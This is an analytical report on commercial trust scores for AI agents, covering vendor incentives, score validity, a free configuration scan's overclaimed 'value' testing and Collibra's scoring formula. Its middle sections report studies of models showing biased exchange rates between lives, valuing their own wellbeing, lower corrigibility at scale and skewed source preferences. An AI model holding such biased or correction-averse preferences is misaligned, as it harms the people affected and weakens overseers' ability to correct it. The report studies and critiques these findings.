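# Commercial trust scores for AI agents: what they measure and who has an incentive to get them right

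## What vendors of agent trust scores sell and who pays for them

A trust score is a number, grade or badge that sums up how far someone can rely on an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent handling a refund, for example, can look up the order, decide whether the claim is good and send the money, whereas a chatbot only tells the customer how to claim. Businesses have begun to give agents this kind of work, and some companies now offer to tell them which agents to trust with it. A rater is a company or system that issues trust scores or certificates for agents.

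Definitions of "agent" vary a good deal. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of prominent agents by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, included only products that met four criteria. A product had to do most of a task without a person steering, and break a broad goal into steps, making at least three tool calls on its own. It also had to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

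### Why a buyer cannot easily judge an agent

An agent runs on a language model, called the base model, which usually comes from another company. The developer adds instructions and connects tools such as email, a payment system or a web browser. The agent also uses data, often the buyer's own. A test on the day of purchase covers the agent only as it is that day, and any of these parts can change afterward. The model supplier may release a new version, the developer may rewrite the instructions, or the buyer's IT department may connect another database.

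Often no one can see every part of a deployed agent. HubSpot, a business software company, sells Breeze, a product that lets customers assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the base model. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product that neither side fully controls. Even the seller may not know the quality of such a product, unlike in the markets economists have long studied, where the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer does not.

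Public documents leave out much of the safety information about AI agents. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents as of 31 December 2025 and tried to fill in 45 fields for each. Eight fields concerned safety, including guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), risk evaluations and third-party testing. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across all the agents. Products for building business agents had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had some public information in all eight.

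Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of the rest either published nothing or relied on documents about the base model. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the main exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. This concentration lets evaluators focus on a handful of models. But much of what makes an agent dangerous comes from its tools, memory and permissions, and a safety report on GPT doesn't cover those of a particular refund agent built on it.

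An empty field in the Index means that the researchers found no public information. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and got substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also left out specialised products such as legal agents. Some of the companies that disclosed nothing may test thoroughly in private, but buyers have no published information to compare.

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, reach a similar result from the security side. They rated 100 agents for the security company Adversa AI and found no public evidence for 83% of the defences they credited to the agents. Adversa has an interest in agents looking insecure, but two pieces of the paper's advice are sound even without the statistics. It recommends scoring every agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up, because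 those two scores can differ by more than the scores of whole classes of agent do. It also recommends treating a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked for problems.

### Six kinds of product

The products differ most in the evidence they use.

- Configuration scans check an agent's settings, permissions and files without testing how it behaves. The Pitstop, a free service run from Buenos Aires, advertises 27 checks in under two minutes and a grade from A+ to F.
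- LLM-judge scores come from a second language model that grades the agent's output. The data-governance company Collibra sells one on a scale from 0 to 100, which it describes in Collibra's *Delivering operational trust for AI agents*.
- Ratings from reasoning traces use the text a model writes while it works towards an answer or action. Mnemom sells software that analyses this text before the agent acts.
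- Drift monitors look for changes in an agent's behaviour over time, measured against an earlier baseline or a stated goal. Mnemom counts "drift stability" as one of five components of its rating. A close relative is the monitoring product in Stanciuc (2026), in *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script*, which also blocks risky actions.
- Ratings by other users collect reports from those who have dealt with the agent or tool. Dominion Observatory's *How Trust Scores Are Computed* describes a version in which the users are themselves agents. They report on tool servers, the programs through which an agent reaches a service such as weather data, and 60% of a server's score comes from reported success rates, delays, errors and uptime.
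- Audited certificates rest on an outside examination against a written standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers AIUC-1, a certificate tied to insurance.

These categories overlap. According to Collibra's announcement, its score comes from LLM judges, but the product's reference page, Collibra's *AI trust score*, describes a weighted average of several factors that also changes when a customer completes an assessment form. The Pitstop checks settings, but a blog post, *Your AI Agent Has Hidden Values It Won't Tell You About* (Lynchini, 2026), also invites readers to use the scan to uncover an agent's "hidden value systems". That would make it a value scan, a product said to reveal what an agent prefers or prioritises, which is a much larger claim than checking settings.

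Some raters combine so many ingredients that the label "trust" covers rather different things. AgentVault's *Trust Score Methodology* (2026) describes a score for Indian businesses in which 25 of 100 points depend on what an agent's maker claims about its legal compliance. AgentVault discloses that it does not check these claims and that the score is neither a quality rating nor a performance benchmark. The open standard in Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* gives a weight of 6 to a model's win rate in head-to-head chatbot contests, 2 to its size, and 1 to reports from a verification service. A model can win such contests by writing good answers, which is useful to know, but it is strange to weight this six times as heavily as verification when deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account.

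### Who pays, and what the score decides

Three parties might pay for an agent's trust score: the developer who builds the agent, the deployer who runs it in a business, and a counterparty, an outsider who has to deal with it, such as a shop that receives an order from a customer's shopping agent.

| Kind of product | Who usually pays | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration scan | The agent's developer or deployer; nobody, if the scan is free | What to fix before the agent goes to work |
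| LLM-judge score | The deployer | Whether to keep an agent running, review it or withdraw it |
| Rating from reasoning traces | The developer or deployer | Whether a counterparty should deal with the agent |
| Drift monitor | The deployer | When to step in |
| Ratings by other users | Often nobody at the point of reading; the rater charges for access or extras | Which agent or tool to use |
| Audited certificate | The developer | Whether a customer should sign the contract |

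Collibra's score is the simplest case because the company that deploys the agent pays for the score, reads it and suffers if it is wrong. A low score can trigger a review or a change in the agent's status on the same platform where the company approved the agent.

Whoever runs an agent installs Mnemom's software and pays for any extras, but the rating is often meant for a stranger. The directory There's An AI For That lists the pricing as "freemium", meaning a free basic service with paid extras, and dates the product's second version to 24 February 2026. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for the Agentic Economy*, Mnemom's founder Alex Garden argues that payment systems can show whether a transaction will go through, but merchants also need to know whether the agent should have started it. He compares the rating to a credit score.

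Developers pay to have their agents audited and use the resulting certificates to persuade customers. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, a strict auditor risks losing the fee to a lenient one, whatever anyone's intentions. AIUC's answer is insurance, which its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", because an insurer that certifies a bad agent may later have to pay for the damage.

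Raters that serve counterparties tend to let people look up scores for free. According to AWS Marketplace's *MolTrust* listing, anyone can look up an agent's score without an account or payment. Rhumb, another rater, charges for data access and business features and says that it never takes money for a higher score. That policy rules out the most blatant conflict of interest, but a milder one remains when the companies that buy these extras are also being rated.

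Some proposals would use the score to make decisions with no person involved. Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, specifies a system that limits how much an agent may spend based on its past behaviour. *AGTP-TRUST* (IETF, 2026) models its scores on consumer credit ratings and has an "issuer" compute and sign them. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, and submission implies no endorsement. They do show how their designers expect scores to be used. When a score controls payments, an error can move money instead of just wasting the time of someone reading a dashboard.

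### How much money is in it

Investors have put a fair amount of money into companies in this area, mostly since the spring of 2026. Geordie AI, which helps businesses govern their agents, raised a $30 million Series A (Kahn, 28 May 2026). NeuralTrust, a Barcelona firm that secures enterprise AI agents, raised $20 million (Dina, June 2026). The UK startup AI Score raised $5.4 million to expand its enterprise AI governance business (Tech.eu, September 2026), and Harbor raised $10 million to handle AI-agent risk (Insurance Journal, October 2026). Mint Security raised $35 million from Accel, Dell Technologies Capital and others, as reported on 1 December.

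Those five sums total about $100 million over six months, but they don't measure the size of the trust-score market. NeuralTrust and Mint mainly sell protection, and an established company like Collibra can launch a score without raising money for it. Funding also reflects investors' hopes, and customers may spend much less.

For certificates, the clearest figure is AIUC's $15 million seed round, which Insurance Journal (2025) and Fortune both reported in July 2025. In *AIUC $40m*, a September post, the adviser Neely (2026) puts the money raised at $40 million, citing a podcast interview with Kvist. It is unclear from the post whether the $40 million includes the first $15 million, so the larger figure needs some caution.

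Established firms are also launching products. Cyara's new platform promises independent proof of quality for every live customer conversation, whether a human or an AI handles it (*Cyara Launches Agentic CX Trust Platform to Provide Independent Proof of Quality*, The Agile Brand Guide, 2 November 2026). Vendors expect demand to keep growing. Collibra quotes a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in which 23% of organisations used agents at least moderately and 74% expected to by 2027, but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them.

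### What a score of 90 would have to mean

In a hypothetical example, a rater tracks a large number of agents and finds that those with a score of 90 cause an incident in 1% of months, while those with a score of 60 do so in 5%. A buyer could use these rates to calculate that, if months are independent, an agent scoring 90 has about an 11% chance of at least one incident in a year, and an agent scoring 60 has about a 46% chance. If an incident costs $50,000, the expected monthly loss is $500 for the first agent and $2,500 for the second, so the safer agent is worth up to $2,000 a month more. Without such data, nobody, including the rater, knows what a score of 90 means.

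Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its issuer says it measures. If both groups of agents caused incidents in 3% of months, the score might still track something, perhaps tidy paperwork, but it would have no validity as a measure of incident risk. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A rater that gives an unchanged agent 90 on Monday and 60 on Tuesday is unreliable, and noise that large would obscure most of the difference between the groups. AgentVault's checklist is probably quite reliable, because a privacy policy either exists or it doesn't. That doesn't make the checklist a valid forecast of incidents, and AgentVault doesn't claim that it is one.

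A score is calibrated if the outcome it is meant to predict occurs as often as the score implies. Suppose a rater says that a score of 90 means one incident in a thousand months, but the true rate is one in a hundred. The score could still separate safer agents from riskier ones, but buyers who relied on the stated rate would face ten times the risk they expected. Most trust scores come with no stated incident rate. Collibra, for example, says a score of 27 out of 100 immediately shows that trust has eroded, but it gives no incident rate for that score.

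A vendor could fairly reply that the market is too young for such tables. With 100 agent-months in each group, the rates above would produce about one incident among agents scoring in the 90s and five among those in the 60s. If the two groups were equally risky, six incidents would still split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. A thousand agent-months per group would give roughly ten incidents against fifty, enough to rule out chance, but few new raters can track that many agents and rely on customers to report incidents. An insurer has an advantage here because its customers report incidents when they file claims. In the meantime, a deployer can still use a reliable score to watch for sudden drops in its own agents, without knowing how much risk a particular score represents.

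The agents in the table would also need to do comparable work. Under a scheme like Sharif's, a high score earns an agent a higher spending limit, and a mistake with a $10,000 limit costs more than the same mistake with a $100 limit. High-scoring agents could then cause larger losses because people trusted the score.

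## A scan for hidden values and the paper it cites

Lynchini's blog post of 16 April 2026 ends with The Pitstop's offer to uncover "hidden value systems" with a scan that also looks for "behavioral drift, and emergent preferences". The Pitstop's published checks cover settings and files. None of them involves asking the agent a question or watching it make a choice.

The Pitstop is a very small vendor. Its home page, *The Full Attack Surface*, lists a team of two, founder Nicholas Lynch and Beeglie, an AI agent whose title is co-founder. The blog post's byline, Beeglie Lynchini, combines the agent's name with a surname that Lynch also uses. All the firm's tools are free, and its page on the product-launch site Product Hunt, *The Pitstop*, shows two followers. We can't infer from one firm this small how often other vendors overclaim. But its check list and the research it cites are public,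 so anyone can compare them.

### What the scan checks

The scan is a script that the owner runs on the same machine as the agent. Many of its checks refer to OpenClaw, a platform for running agents that can use a computer's files and commands. The Pitstop promises "exactly 27 security checks" in version 1.1 of its *Scan Privacy Policy* (2026) but describes 21. Those 21 cover environment flags that switch off safety features, login requirements, backups, file permissions, encryption, logging, disk space and the controls on sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of a job. One check looks for a file called MEMORY.md, but the scanner doesn't read the contents of memory files, so it would miss anything the agent had written there about whom to favour.

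The firm's white paper, *The AI Agent Liability Gap* (Lynch and Beeglie, 2026), lists all 27 checks, including the six missing ones. Those six cover access to memory files, software updates, identity files, limits on tools, protection against data leaks, and defences against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). None of them tests the agent's values either. No check on the full list compares the agent's behaviour with an earlier baseline, which is necessary for measuring drift.

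Lynchini argues that every agent inherits its values from its base model. If so, a scan for values should at least record the base model, but none of the 27 checks does. An owner could replace GPT-4o with another company's model without changing the grade, but loosening the permissions on one folder would lower it.

The scoring is also unclear. Lynch and Beeglie start from 100 and deduct 15 points for each critical failure, 10 for each high, 5 for each medium and 2 for each low. The privacy policy gives an example of an agent that failed two checks, memory encryption and daily backups, and scored 92%. Lynch and Beeglie class both failures as critical, which would make the score 70. The 92% looks like the share of checks passed, since 25 out of 27 is 92.6%, but the example may be only an illustration.

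The number of checks has also changed. Version 1.0 of The Pitstop's *Scan Privacy Policy* gave it as 20, and *Beta Tester Brief* (Lynchini and Beeglie, 2026) gives both 20 and 24. Such changes are normal for a product in its first months, but they mean that grades from March and late April aren't based on the same test.

### From 43 to 100 in 70 minutes

Lynch and Beeglie report that an agent's score rose from 43 out of 100, an F, to 100 in about 70 minutes. The Pitstop (2026) repeated the result in a press release on 29 April, and Lynch, in *The Pitstop*, used it again to launch the scanner on Product Hunt. The agent had been running for about seven weeks, with access to shell commands, files, the web and messaging. It failed five checks, three critical, one high and one low, and the deductions of 45, 10 and 2 points add up to the 57 points missing from its first score.

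Most of the repairs were sensible. Lynch and Beeglie spent 35 minutes restricting the agent to a list of approved commands, 13 approved web domains and its own folder. They also put sub-agents in sandboxes, restarted the log and cleared orphaned processes. But they switched on the list of approved commands before setting up a way to approve anything else, which locked the agent out of its shell until a human stepped in. They report this mistake openly, and it is probably the most useful lesson in the case study.

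The repair for prompt injection is odd because the white paper describes a change to the scanner but none to the agent. The agent failed at first because the scanner had found only one layer of defence. According to the white paper, "the scanner was updated to recognize three defense layers", and the check then passed. The update may well have corrected a false alarm, but it accounted for 15 of the 57 points, and without them the agent would have finished on 85.

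An agent's permissions, sandbox and log files can all be changed in an hour, but changing them doesn't alter the preferences its base model acquired in training. New instructions can change how an agent behaves within seconds, and Lynch and Beeglie did add some guidelines on handling sub-agents. But the scan didn't measure behaviour before or after, so the jump from 43 to 100 is no evidence of what the agent prefers.

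The vendor's best reply is in its own white paper, where Lynch and Beeglie write that a static assessment evaluates configuration while adversarial testing evaluates behaviour. They compare the first to checking that a lock is there and the second to trying to pick it. They propose a behavioural test called SERA, with 35 attack scenarios. An agent would get 0 for going along with the attack and 3 for refusing, recognising the attack and alerting its operator. This would test behaviour, but it would measure resistance to manipulation rather than values. The SERA certificate on the firm's home page is for people, who have to spot phishing messages within a time limit.

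The white paper also proposes an "Infinity Bond", a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent's behaviour serves its owner's interests. It is based on four things: SERA results, consistent behaviour, an intact audit trail and uptime. An agent that rejected every refund claim from one country could do well on all four, and rejecting them consistently would raise its score.

The Pitstop doesn't seem to have added a value test since the blog post. The home page lists four tools: the agent scan, a short phishing quiz, the SERA certificate and a system of cryptographic identities for agents and their owners. The firm's second launch on Product Hunt was a compliance scanner that maps the same 27 checks to Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act.

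The scan seems worth two minutes of an owner's time as a free security check. Anyone can read the script, and an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage whatever its preferences are. The only problem is the claim about values. Lynchini's own blog post recommends "systematic preference testing" as a basis for trust, and the cited paper does this testing but the scan does not.

### How the cited paper measures preferences

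The cited paper, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), examines whether a language model's choices fit together well enough to count as a value system. The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 models on them.

The researchers show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It must answer with only the letter. They then swap the order and ask again, because some models fall back on one letter when they have no clear preference. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. A model that always answers A picks each outcome half the time across both orders, and the researchers treat that as indifference. In most experiments they run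 each prompt ten times, which gives 20 answers per pair.

They then fit a random-utility model to the answers. Each outcome gets a utility that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two means are equal, the formula gives 50%. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, it gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The fitting procedure looks for the means and variances that best reproduce all the answers at once.

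With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers start with a random selection, then add pairs whose fitted means are close together and whose outcomes have been compared only a few times. They test the fit by how well it predicts the model's choices. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose choices were also more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

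To get an exchange rate between lives, they use outcomes with different numbers of people from each country and fit a curve for each:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b are constants for that country. The exchange rate is the ratio of the numbers of people at which two countries have equal utility. If both curves have the same a, this ratio is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a, so small changes in the measured utilities can change it a lot. A ratio of 10 to 1 corresponds to a gap in b of only 2.3 times a, and halving that gap would reduce the ratio to about 3 to 1.

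Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The models' answers are consistent, but that alone doesn't show that a model wants anything. A model that knew how much animals weigh would also answer consistently when asked which of two is heavier, and the same formula would fit those answers well, without the model caring about weight. As further evidence, the researchers showed that they could predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. That test still measures only what a model writes about a hypothetical choice.

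### The vendor's figures against the paper

Several of Lynchini's numbers match the paper, including the number of models, the number of outcomes and the 60% figure. Mazeika and colleagues also report, as Lynchini says, that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. They report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the life-for-life ratios describe one model from 2024, and Lynchini presents them as a warning about every agent.

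Lynchini's claim that Nigerian and Pakistani lives are "valued below baseline" is backwards. In the paper, GPT-4o ranks Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American ones. Arctotherium's *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* gives the full order from highest to lowest: Nigerians, each valued at about 20 Americans, then Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, four European nationalities and Americans. The 10 to 1 figure uses Japan as its baseline, so Nigerians and Pakistanis both rank above it. A company that relied on the blog post to correct its agent's bias would make the bias worse.

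Lynchini also writes that the model "would deny every one of these" preferences if asked. Mazeika and colleagues write only that GPT-4o "may deny" preferring one country's population to another, and they give no count of denials. Lynchini treats the denial as certain and extends it to all the preferences.

Corrigibility is a willingness to accept changes to one's values. To score it, Mazeika and colleagues take two outcomes, note which the model prefers, and measure how it rates a future in which that preference has flipped. A model gets a low score if it dislikes large flips more than small ones. Larger models tend to score lower. Lynchini gives the relationship as −64.0%, first calling it a correlation and later listing it as "Corrigibility decrease with scale". The paper's charts print correlations as percentages, so the figure is a correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, not a 64%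 drop in corrigibility. Its square is 0.41, so capability statistically accounts for about 41% of the variation in scores between models.

Lynchini concludes from this that models "increasingly resist having their values changed". Mazeika and colleagues caution against that reading, writing that their findings don't show today's models to "actively resist" attempts to change what they value. The researchers had models rate hypothetical futures and did not observe any of them resisting retraining.

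Lynchini's placement of the models between Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris is also less reliable than it looks. The politicians were simulated. The researchers told another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to be each politician and recorded its answers on 150 policies. They then reduced the 150 answers to a two-dimensional chart, and they warn that its axes have no predefined meaning. A point that lies between two others on such a chart may not lie between them in the full data. The paper supports the weaker claim that the models had similar political preferences and leaned left.

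Lynchini finally argues that AI agents discount the future hyperbolically, as people do, and will therefore fall for scams that demand immediate action. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, and a hyperbolic curve fit the models' choices best. But the researchers interpreted this as a sign that models put considerable weight on the long term. They didn't test urgent scams, and choices between money now and money later are weak evidence of how an agent will treat an email marked "act now".

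### What happens when the model may answer "no preference"

The best-known result in the paper depends on giving the model no neutral option. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original paper. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of the comparisons, and every country received the same score.

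This suggests another explanation for the "denial". A model that says all lives are equal when that answer is allowed, but picks a side when forced to choose, may be giving consistent answers to two different questions. Khan and colleagues go further and attribute such outputs largely to how the question is put. They used a simpler calculation than Mazeika and colleagues, averaging ratings instead of fitting curves, and this test covered only GPT-4o.

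A defender of the original method can point out that it already allows for indifference. If GPT-4o had no leaning, swapping the order of the countries should have brought every pair to about 50–50, and it didn't. "No preference" may also just be the polite answer the model learned in training. Taking both results at face value, I think GPT-4o had a leaning that showed up only when it had to choose. Whether that matters depends on the agent's job. An agent with one free appointment and two patients has to choose between them, but an agent that approves or rejects refund claims one at a time doesn't, so a forced choice is a poor model of its work.

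The question's wording raises another doubt about whether the answers show whose lives a model values more. The prompt presents two observations about the world and doesn't say what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. A model could treat the observations as two pieces of good news and pick the more surprising one.

Other format changes also affected the results. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 survey questions and varied only the order of the options and whether the answer was a number or a phrase. The resulting shifts were often larger than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models to give reasons before rating a cover letter significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. This matters because many agents reason before they act, while the forced-choice test only allows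 a one-letter answer.

In their own checks, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, added typos, changed the labels and buried the questions in long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated throughout, so the ranking seems to hold when only the presentation changes and the model must still pick A or B. But an individual exchange rate can be unreliable even when the correlation over a long list of outcomes is high, because the rate depends on a small gap between two curves. Khan and colleagues say their results don't make value measurement fundamentally invalid. They recommend deciding on the analysis in advance and having others try to break the result.

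### Whether stated preferences predict what agents do

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. The two often differ in people, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences, but a company deploying an agent cares about its revealed preferences.

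Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the connection directly. They measured the preferences of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using the same kind of fit. It predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found carries over to models from 2026. Then they gave the models four writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their piece won a competition. In one version the model had ranked that outcome high, and in the other it had ranked it low. Language-model judges compared the two pieces without knowing which was which.

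The pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models could do better when plainly told to try hard. Pieces written under that instruction won 76.8% of comparisons, and the instruction worked in 25 of the 28 combinations. Pieces from models described as "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%.

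A vendor of value scans could use one result. When the prize money would go to a harmful cause, the models wrote worse pieces, which won only 40.5% of comparisons against pieces with no stated cause. So what is at stake can affect the quality of a model's work, even if its fine-grained ranking of countries and policies doesn't. Effort may also be the wrong place to look for an agent's bias, which is more likely to show in whom it picks. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

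Strategic games show a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated preferences with their choices in three social dilemmas, games in which each player's own payoff conflicts with the common good. When the models were given no special persona, their stated preferences implied more concern for others and the environment than their choices did. Their choices in one game, however, helped predict their choices in another. This suggests that a buyer should give more weight to how an agent acts than to the preferences it states.

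Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, did that with 12 agent models that searched for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and sat at the same position in the results but came from different websites. Every model favoured some sources. When an item from a favoured source met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured source, the agents still picked it about two-thirds of the time. When the item from the disfavoured source was the worse one, they almost never picked it. Hiding the source weakened the bias, and putting a favoured source's name on an item made agents pick it more often. This finding is more practical than the exchange rate between Americans and Japanese, since a company whose purchasing agent skips better offers because of the website they come from is losing money today.

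Evidence also suggests that testing the base model isn't enough. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a May 2026 benchmark by Dong, Feng and colleagues called Agent-ValueBench, which has 394 environments and 4,335 tasks in which values conflict. They found that an agent's values differ from those of its base model and depend on the agent's skills and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If so, Lynchini's idea that agents inherit their values from the base model is at best partly right. Published tests of the few common base models would be an inexpensive starting point, but a value scan would have to test the agent itself.

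### What a real value scan would cost

A small version of the forced-choice test might use 50 outcomes. For a refund agent, these could include a customer in Nigeria getting a refund, the company saving $100, or another model replacing the agent. Fifty outcomes make 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. Asking about each pair five times in each order takes 1,225 × 2 × 5 = 12,250 queries. To finish in the two minutes The Pitstop advertises, the test would have to run about 100 queries a second. With 20 queries running at once and three seconds for each, it would take about half an hour.

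The queries need to go through the agent with its own instructions and tools, since these can change the answers, but including them makes each query longer. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions total 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning, and the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Each query then costs 1.5 cents.

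| Test | Queries | Cost at 1.5 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 outcomes, every pair, both orders, five samples | 12,250 | $184 |
| The same, plus a run on the base model without the agent's instructions | 24,500 | $368 |
| Both runs again with a "no preference" option | 49,000 | $735 |
| 500 outcomes, every pair, both orders, ten samples | 2,495,000 | $37,425 |

The prices are assumptions, and a top model could cost several times as much. Choosing pairs adaptively, as Mazeika and colleagues did, would cut the number of queries. Ten answers reveal little about a single pair, because the standard error for an evenly split pair is about 16 percentage points. The fit can still work because each outcome appears in 49 pairs, which gives 490 answers. The second row of the table would show how much of the result comes from the agent's setup, and the third would show whether the agent still has a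 preference when it is free not to have one.

A test of actions is harder to build. A company could give its refund agent claims that differ only in the customer's country, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account. If the agent approved 80% of claims from one country and 75% from another, the company would need about 1,100 claims from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten model calls per claim, the test would take 22,000 calls and cost about $330. Most of the expense would be staff time to write realistic claims and build the dummy account. The company would also have to repeat the test after each change to the agent.

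## A governance platform's trust score, calculated by hand

Collibra publishes enough of its scoring formula for anyone to calculate a deployed agent's score. Its announcement presents the judge-based AI Trust Score as an alternative to "relying on documentation or one-off assessments". But in the weighted average on its reference page, documentation is one factor and the judges' verdicts are at most one other.

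### The formula at equal weights

Customers register each agent with Collibra, along with each version of it. A version's score combines four factors, each running from 0 to 100:

S = (w₁D + w₂L + w₃I + w₄M) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

D is documentation, L is progress through the customer's lifecycle stages, I is data integrity, and M is the percentage of monitoring checks that the version passed over the last seven days. The w's are weights.

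Collibra bases the documentation score on whether the version has an owner, whether it has a description, and whether its parent agent is linked to a business use. Meeting all three conditions earns 100, meeting two earns 60, and meeting one earns 40. Any non-empty description counts. A version in the second of four lifecycle stages gets 50 for progress. The data integrity score depends on what the customer has recorded about the agent's data.

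For example, a refund agent might have complete records and be in its last lifecycle stage, with every factor given a weight of 1. If the past week has no monitoring data, Collibra drops M and its weight from the formula, and the three remaining factors, all perfect, give a score of 100. With monitoring data, the score is 75 + M/4.

| Checks passed in the past week | Calculation | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
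| No monitoring data | (100 + 100 + 100) / 3 | 100 |
| 100% | (100 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 | 100 |
| 60% | (100 + 100 + 100 + 60) / 4 | 90 |
| 0% | (100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4 | 75 |

If its other three factors are perfect, an agent version scores 75 when it fails every monitoring check and 100 when it isn't monitored at all. Turning monitoring on can therefore lower that version's score but can't raise it. Monitoring can raise the score of a version with poor records. If the other three factors average 60, a 90% pass rate raises the score from 60 to 67.5.

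Collibra's own example of a low score, 27, is hard to reach with this formula. At equal weights, complete records guarantee at least 75, so a 27 requires large gaps in the records. Failed checks alone could produce it only if the customer gave monitoring a weight of 8, which makes the score 300/11, or about 27.

Failed checks affect scores even less at the higher levels of the registry. The parent agent's score has four factors, including the average score of its versions. If its only version fails every check and scores 75, an agent with otherwise perfect records gets about 94. The score for the business use that the agent serves has five factors, including the average for the linked technology. With otherwise perfect records and a low risk rating, the business use gets 97. Collibra's *Interpreting and improving the AI trust score of an asset* applies the monitoring factor to the parent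 agent too, contrary to the reference page. The agent would then get 75, but the business use would still get 95.

### Why personal data can raise the score

A version scores 60 on the data-integrity factor if its records link it to the data it uses, and 100 if that data is also classified as personally identifiable information. As the reference page is worded, an agent that uses customers' correctly labelled home addresses gets 100, while one that uses only public weather data gets 60. When monitoring is on and the factors are weighted equally, this 40-point difference changes the total score by 10 points.

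Collibra's *Edit the AI Trust Score settings* gives a more sensible criterion, which is met if someone has recorded whether the data is personal, whether the answer is True or False. This rewards the customer for checking. Collibra likewise gives a business use 10 points for a "High" risk rating and none for a missing one, because a high rating at least shows that someone assessed the risk.

The two pages are still inconsistent about the weather agent. The classification check for agent versions covers only data linked to the base model, not data the agent reaches through its tools. A refund agent probably gets its customer records through a tool, so the check could miss the most sensitive data it handles.

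### What counts as a pass

The monitoring factor doesn't always involve an LLM judge. Collibra collects results from whichever platform runs the agent, and Collibra's *AI monitoring for AI agents* defines a pass differently for each platform.

| Platform | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Databricks | An LLM judge gives the interaction a passing verdict |
| Azure AI Foundry | The agent passes a check in Azure's continuous evaluation |
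| Snowflake Cortex AI | A record scores at least 0.8 in an evaluation run; live traffic doesn't count |
| AWS Bedrock | A call to the agent goes through without an error |
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | A request completes successfully |

According to the announcement, every agent gets a score "on the same scale", but the scores measure different things on different platforms. On Bedrock or Gemini, a refund agent could send every refund to the wrong customer and still pass 100% of its checks, as long as the software returned no errors. Collibra acknowledges this for Gemini, calling the result "a simpler signal than an LLM judge verdict".

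Collibra's rules are stricter for agents on Databricks, where it counts a missing verdict against the agent. If a judge passes 90 interactions, fails 2 and returns no usable verdict on 8, Collibra reports a pass rate of 90%, while Databricks leaves out the 8 and reports 98%. Collibra still ignores missing weeks.

### What Collibra can say in reply

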